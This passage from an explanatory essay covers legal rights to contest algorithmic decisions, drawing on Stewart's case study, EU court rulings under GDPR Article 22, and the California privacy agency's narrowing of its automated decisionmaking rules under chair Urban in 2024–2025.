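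Stewart, an independent researcher, collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, housing and credit. He recorded how much evidence about the system the challengers had obtained. Among the 120 resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence and in one of the 11 where they had none. In that case, public outcry and pressure from legislators led to the reversal of mass lockouts in California's unemployment benefits system. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

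Evidence did not always help. Six of the failures were claims against online platforms. Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for their users' content, defeated these claims regardless of how much the challengers knew.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures cannot show that evidence causes success. Challengers with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove. The comparison group is also very small, at eleven cases. Stewart did all the coding himself. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which comes close to treating a strong case as one with access to evidence. The paper is inconsistent about how many cases outside the platform group failed despite access to evidence. Its table implies two, while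 the text gives three in one place and one in another.

Stewart's proposed remedy, which does not depend on the statistics, would give anyone refused by an algorithm 30 days to request access to a test version of it. The applicant could try up to 50 altered inputs and see how the result changed, but not how the model works inside. If an apparently irrelevant change turned a refusal into an approval, the applicant would have grounds for appeal, and the company would have to justify the difference. Stewart also wants unannounced audits, because a company might rig the test version to behave better than the real one.

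Ana could use such a system to remove the $9,000 debt and see her score pass 640, but only if she knew that the debt was in her file. Testing therefore supplements the notice that Kaminski and Urban call for. It would help an applicant more if she suspected that the software had lowered her score because of her age or name. Under Kaminski and Urban's framework, a contestation rule could include a right to test. Stewart believes that reinterpreting the GDPR could also provide this right, without new legislation.

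### How the European right has fared

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 broadly in some respects. In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision. This closed a loophole for organisations that prepare a decision and leave the last step to someone else.

On 27 February 2025 the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such decisions work, and said the right's main purpose is to let people contest them. Kaminski and Urban had linked explanation to contestation in the same way four years earlier.

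In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) thinks the ruling will nevertheless make AI decisions harder to contest. The court excluded information too technical for a lay person to understand, including the mathematical formula behind a decision. The company therefore writes the explanation, and the applicant cannot have an expert check it against the system. For some complex models, different methods produce contradictory explanations. Metikoš objects that people have "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". If the company claims disclosure would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests. Metikoš expects companies to use this step to delay, because regulators and courts are already overloaded.

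Some of this is prediction that Metikoš published within six months of the ruling. Most applicants would also learn more from a plain account than from a formula. The court suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. That resembles Stewart's test, except that the company chooses which data to change and has little reason to choose data that would embarrass it.

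Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that courts mostly use AI to assist judges, so the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover that use. Yazgan (2026), comparing European and American approaches, finds that ambiguities in Article 22 also limit its effect. Other parts of the GDPR can fill some of the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* describes courts and regulators applying the GDPR's transparency and fairness requirements to automated decisions.

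The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers some decisions in which AI only assists a human. Article 86 entitles the people affected to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But Metikoš and van Domselaar observe that, apart from a right to lodge a complaint, the Act gives affected people no procedure for challenging the result.

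## Her record as chair of the privacy agency

Urban chaired the board that wrote California's rules on automated decisions. Proposition 24 required the agency to let people opt out of a business's use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) and find out how the business uses it, but did not define the term. The board did not settle on a definition until 2025, four years after Urban became chair. The same package of rules covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, in which a business weighs the dangers of how it handles personal information.

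### The first drafts and the votes of 2024

The agency first asked the public for ideas in 2021. Two of the original board members, Lydia de la Torre and Vinhcent Le, worked on the early drafts as a subcommittee. The board took up its first draft on automated decision-making technology in December 2023. That draft covered software that made decisions or helped people make them. By 2024 the drafters had narrowed it so that software that helped people decide was covered only if it helped "substantially", such as a program whose score a manager treats as a key factor. The draft also applied to some profiling of workers, students and people in public places, to the training of certain AI systems, and to behavioural advertising, including a company's advertisements to its own customers.

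In March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to keep advancing the draft. In November it voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking, with Urban in the majority. The one vote against came from Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had sponsored and helped write Proposition 24.

Formal rulemaking began on 22 November 2024, and the agency had a year to finish it. The public sent 630 submissions, according to the transcript of the board's April 2025 meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft, about 165 from industry and 13 from civil society organisations. Urban warned that these counts could be misleading, because one comment represented 56 labour and civil liberties groups.

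### How the board narrowed the rules

On 4 April 2025 Mactaggart moved to pause the work while staff reported on the legal risks. Critics had threatened to sue on several grounds. Some said compulsory notices and risk assessments violated the First Amendment by forcing businesses to speak. Others said the agency had exceeded its powers, and Mactaggart largely agreed. He argued that a privacy law with a few lines about ADMT did not authorise the board to regulate AI "through the back door". He also cited the agency's own estimates of $3.5 billion in costs and 98,000 lost jobs in the early years.

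Mactaggart's account of drafting Proposition 24 weakened part of this argument. He said he and his colleagues had taken its ADMT language from the GDPR but deliberately left out the word "solely", because limiting the law to solely automated decisions would have created a "huge loophole". He had come to regret the omission, but it gave the agency good reason to cover some decisions in which people took part. His case was stronger on advertising. He said Proposition 24 had intentionally left businesses free to advertise to their own customers.

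Urban argued against the pause, saying that the agency's lawyers had considered the legal risks from the beginning and had kept the rules much narrower than the statute. When another member, Jeffrey Worthe, suggested dropping automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from the package, she said this would create a new legal risk because the law required the agency to regulate it. But she also raised removing behavioural advertising as a possible compromise. Later in the meeting she told her colleagues that their conversation was itself "inviting litigation", according to *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

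Staff had prepared three alternative definitions of ADMT. The broadest included software that merely assisted a human decision. The narrowest covered only significant decisions made without human oversight. Between them was a definition based on software that replaces human decisionmaking, and the text that emerged was closest to that. The board sent staff away to narrow the draft, as Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025) reported, and they returned in May with these changes:

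| | Draft of November 2024 | Text adopted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Software covered** | Executes a decision, replaces human decisionmaking or substantially facilitates it | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking |
| **Uses that give people ADMT rights** | Significant decisions, extensive profiling, behavioural advertising and some training | Significant decisions |
| **References to AI** | In the provisions on training | None |
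| **Share of CCPA businesses affected by the ADMT rules** | 25%, 50% or 100% in staff's scenarios | At most about 10%, by staff's preliminary estimate |

Staff estimated that the new draft would cut businesses' first-year costs by 64% overall and by 83% for ADMT. Governor Newsom, who can remove Urban at will, wrote that he was "pleased" with the board's decision to narrow the rules, according to the National Law Review.

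Urban meant her description of the draft as "cut to the bone" as a warning, though the same publication presented it as good news for business. The transcript of the 1 May meeting, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025), shows that she praised the staff's work and was willing to send the draft out for public comment. But she thought that it favoured businesses more than the board had requested in April, and that little more could be removed without falling short of the statute.

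Her strongest objections concerned cybersecurity. The cost estimates included what businesses would spend on audits, but not what their customers and trading partners would lose if delayed audits allowed more breaches. She opposed the slower of two proposed timetables and reluctantly accepted the faster one.

She also worried about a provision that let businesses put the ADMT notice inside their general notice about data collection. She said important information should not end up "buried in a bunch of texts". Her surveys with Hoofnagle on what consumers know about privacy support that concern.

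### The vote of July 2025

The May draft drew another 575 pages from 70 commenters. Staff recommended no further changes, and the board adopted the rules 5–0 on 24 July. Urban asked for the motion, Mactaggart made it, and both voted for it, according to the meeting transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Mactaggart now called the package "streamlined" and pointed out that the board could amend anything that proved unworkable.

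Urban conceded that the result "isn't exactly what I would like", and she still thought the timetable for cybersecurity audits was too slow. She defended the rules as "a floor" the board could build on, and argued that regulations were much easier to change than a ballot measure. She promised to keep watching how the rules worked for businesses and the public, and urged her colleagues to be ready to address harms the rules did not cover.

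California's Office of Administrative Law approved the package in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements. The largest businesses must certify their first cybersecurity audits by April 2028, and the smallest have until April 2030.

### A rejected job applicant

Wilson (2025) explains in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* that significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education and employment. Suppose that in 2027 Maya applies for a warehouse job with a company covered by the CCPA. The company's software scores her application and rejects it without anyone at the company looking at it.

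Before using the software, the company must tell Maya what kinds of personal information affect the score and how it will use the result. It must also describe the alternative process for people who opt out, though it doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. In principle, she can then choose that alternative.

In practice, the company can often refuse an opt-out. It can do so if it uses the hiring software only to assess whether a person can do the job, and the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. It can also refuse if it lets applicants appeal to a qualified human. Either exception is enough, so a company that qualifies for the first does not have to offer Maya an appeal.

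After the rejection, Maya can ask why the company used the software, how its logic worked and how the company used her score. The answer might show that the software overlooked two years of forklift experience. The CCPA separately lets her ask the company to correct inaccurate personal information, but it does not require the company to reconsider her application.

Her position is much better if the company has chosen to offer an appeal. The reviewer must understand the software's output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

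The company might have a recruiter review every score before it rejects anyone. If the recruiter understands the scores, considers the rest of each application and has authority to overrule the software, the software is not ADMT under the California rules, and Maya loses her rights to notice, opt-out and explanation under those rules. She keeps them if the recruiter merely approves the software's recommendations.

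This is a serious weakness in the definition. Maya cannot see how carefully the recruiter works, and the company is the first to decide whether the rules apply to it. Neil Martin of Working Partnerships USA, a community group in San Jose, told the board in July that many employers would not decide honestly. Even an honest employer may overlook its recruiters' automation bias.

### Compared with the 2021 article

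The California rules match part of what Kaminski and Urban recommended. They specify in some detail what the notice must contain, and their standard for a human reviewer would prevent the one-sentence confirmation that Ana received from her bank. They also combine individual rights with duties on companies, as the article urged. A business must review its risk assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change that creates new harms or weakens its safeguards.

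But the ADMT rules include the right to contest, the article's central proposal, only as an option for companies that want to refuse opt-outs. The difference is large because Maya has to opt out before she knows how the software will treat her, whereas a right to contest would help her once she had a result to dispute. The rules give someone whose employer uses the hiring exception an explanation but no procedure for acting on it.

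Much of the gap exists because the statute directs the agency to write rules on access and opt-out but does not mention appeals. Staff lawyers, not Urban, presented the appeal provision to the board, and the provision's resemblance to her article does not show that the article influenced it.

### Objections from business

On the day of the vote, the California Chamber of Commerce predicted "significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy" (CalChamber, 2025). Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, had told the board that the revisions had cut businesses' direct costs over ten years from more than $10 billion to $4.8 billion. He put the benefits at $282 billion, up from $192 billion, partly because a commenter had found a math error in the earlier estimate.

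These figures cover the whole package, so they do not settle the argument about ADMT. In May the agency's staff had singled out the reduction in cybercrime as a benefit they could measure, so audits might justify their cost even if the hiring rules did not. The estimates are also very uncertain. In April, Worthe had complained of forecasts for the state's economy that ranged from a loss of $30 billion to a gain of $280 billion.

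The Chamber also accused the board of seemingly ignoring some 400 pages of comments. The final round of comments did not change the text, but earlier rounds had helped bring about the cuts of April and May. The agency's general counsel, Philip Laird, promised a written response to every comment.

Mactaggart had raised a subtler problem in May. A company that assigns drivers by algorithm might have to collect their race, gender and sexual orientation to prove that it was not discriminating, an odd result for a privacy law. Worthe replied that an app that simply sends the nearest car does not need this information. That reply addresses deliberate discrimination, but an apparently neutral rule could still give some groups less work, which is hard to detect without data about them.

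Mactaggart also doubted that a small business could verify software it had bought from Microsoft, and wanted to require only reasonable efforts. "You don't get to discriminate, even if you're a small business," Urban answered. Staff added that civil rights law already applied to these businesses, and that they would have to meet the proposed standard only if they wanted to use the exception.

### Objections from privacy and labour groups

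The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, thought the board had given in to lobbying. In May, EPIC (2025) blamed pressure from the technology industry, some state lawmakers and Newsom. After the July vote, EPIC (2025) called the rules "significantly watered down" and said the early drafts had protected privacy much better.

Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center brought the same complaint to the July meeting on behalf of 70 labour and civil society groups. She said the board had adopted none of the recommendations in their January letter and the new definitions left many workers unprotected. An Uber driver said he had struggled to find out what information the company had used when it deactivated his account.

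Urban replied to these groups that the rules were a floor and that the board was listening. She had also noted in May that state legislators were already working on stronger measures. This is a reasonable defence of adopting a limited rule before the deadline, but it depends on what later boards do, and her pledge to monitor the rules does not bind them.

Monitoring will also be difficult. Businesses can conduct their own risk assessments, and each year they need to send the agency only summary information, such as how many they completed. The agency sees a full report only if it or the Attorney General asks for one. Brandie Nonnecke, a board member, worried that companies would be "writing the exam by which they're graded". Staff replied that an executive must vouch for the annual submission and that enforcement lawyers could demand the reports. Those powers will matter most when the agency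 already has reason to suspect a company.

### A federal floor or a national standard

Congress could undo much of this work through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2022 Urban's board voted unanimously to oppose the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have replaced much of California's privacy law with national rules. Urban held that a federal law should set minimum protections and leave states free to go further. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 raised the same issue, but neither bill became law. The SECURE Data Act raised it again in 2026.

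The main argument for a single standard is that a company operating in all fifty states should not have to follow many different privacy laws. A national law would also protect people whose states have no privacy law. A federal floor would give those people the same protection without taking rights away from Californians, but it would not give businesses uniform rules.

California has tried to reduce the resulting duplication. Staff wrote an example showing how a company could reuse a risk assessment prepared under Colorado's rules. They could not say that complying with Colorado's rules was enough, because California's administrative law restricts how an agency can adopt another state's requirements.

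Preemption also affected the debate over the ADMT rules. Mactaggart warned in April 2025 that going too far would be "a complete gift" to people who wanted Congress to override the agency. At the July meeting, an opponent of the weaker text argued instead that an agency defending its leadership on privacy should demonstrate that leadership with strong rules. By then the US Senate had voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the agency had opposed.

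### The agency in late 2026

The agency's other large project under Urban addresses a recurring problem in her research, which is that people rarely use rights that take effort to exercise. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, launched in January 2026, lets Californians send one deletion request to hundreds of data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days. They compare their records with coded versions of the details people submit. Because a misspelled name can prevent a match, people can enter several names and email addresses. Brokers must check each email address separately.

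Kemp, who became executive director in April 2025, is due to leave in January 2027. That month, the ADMT requirements will start to apply to businesses that already use the technology, and Urban's board will begin to learn how many employers treat their software as outside the definition.
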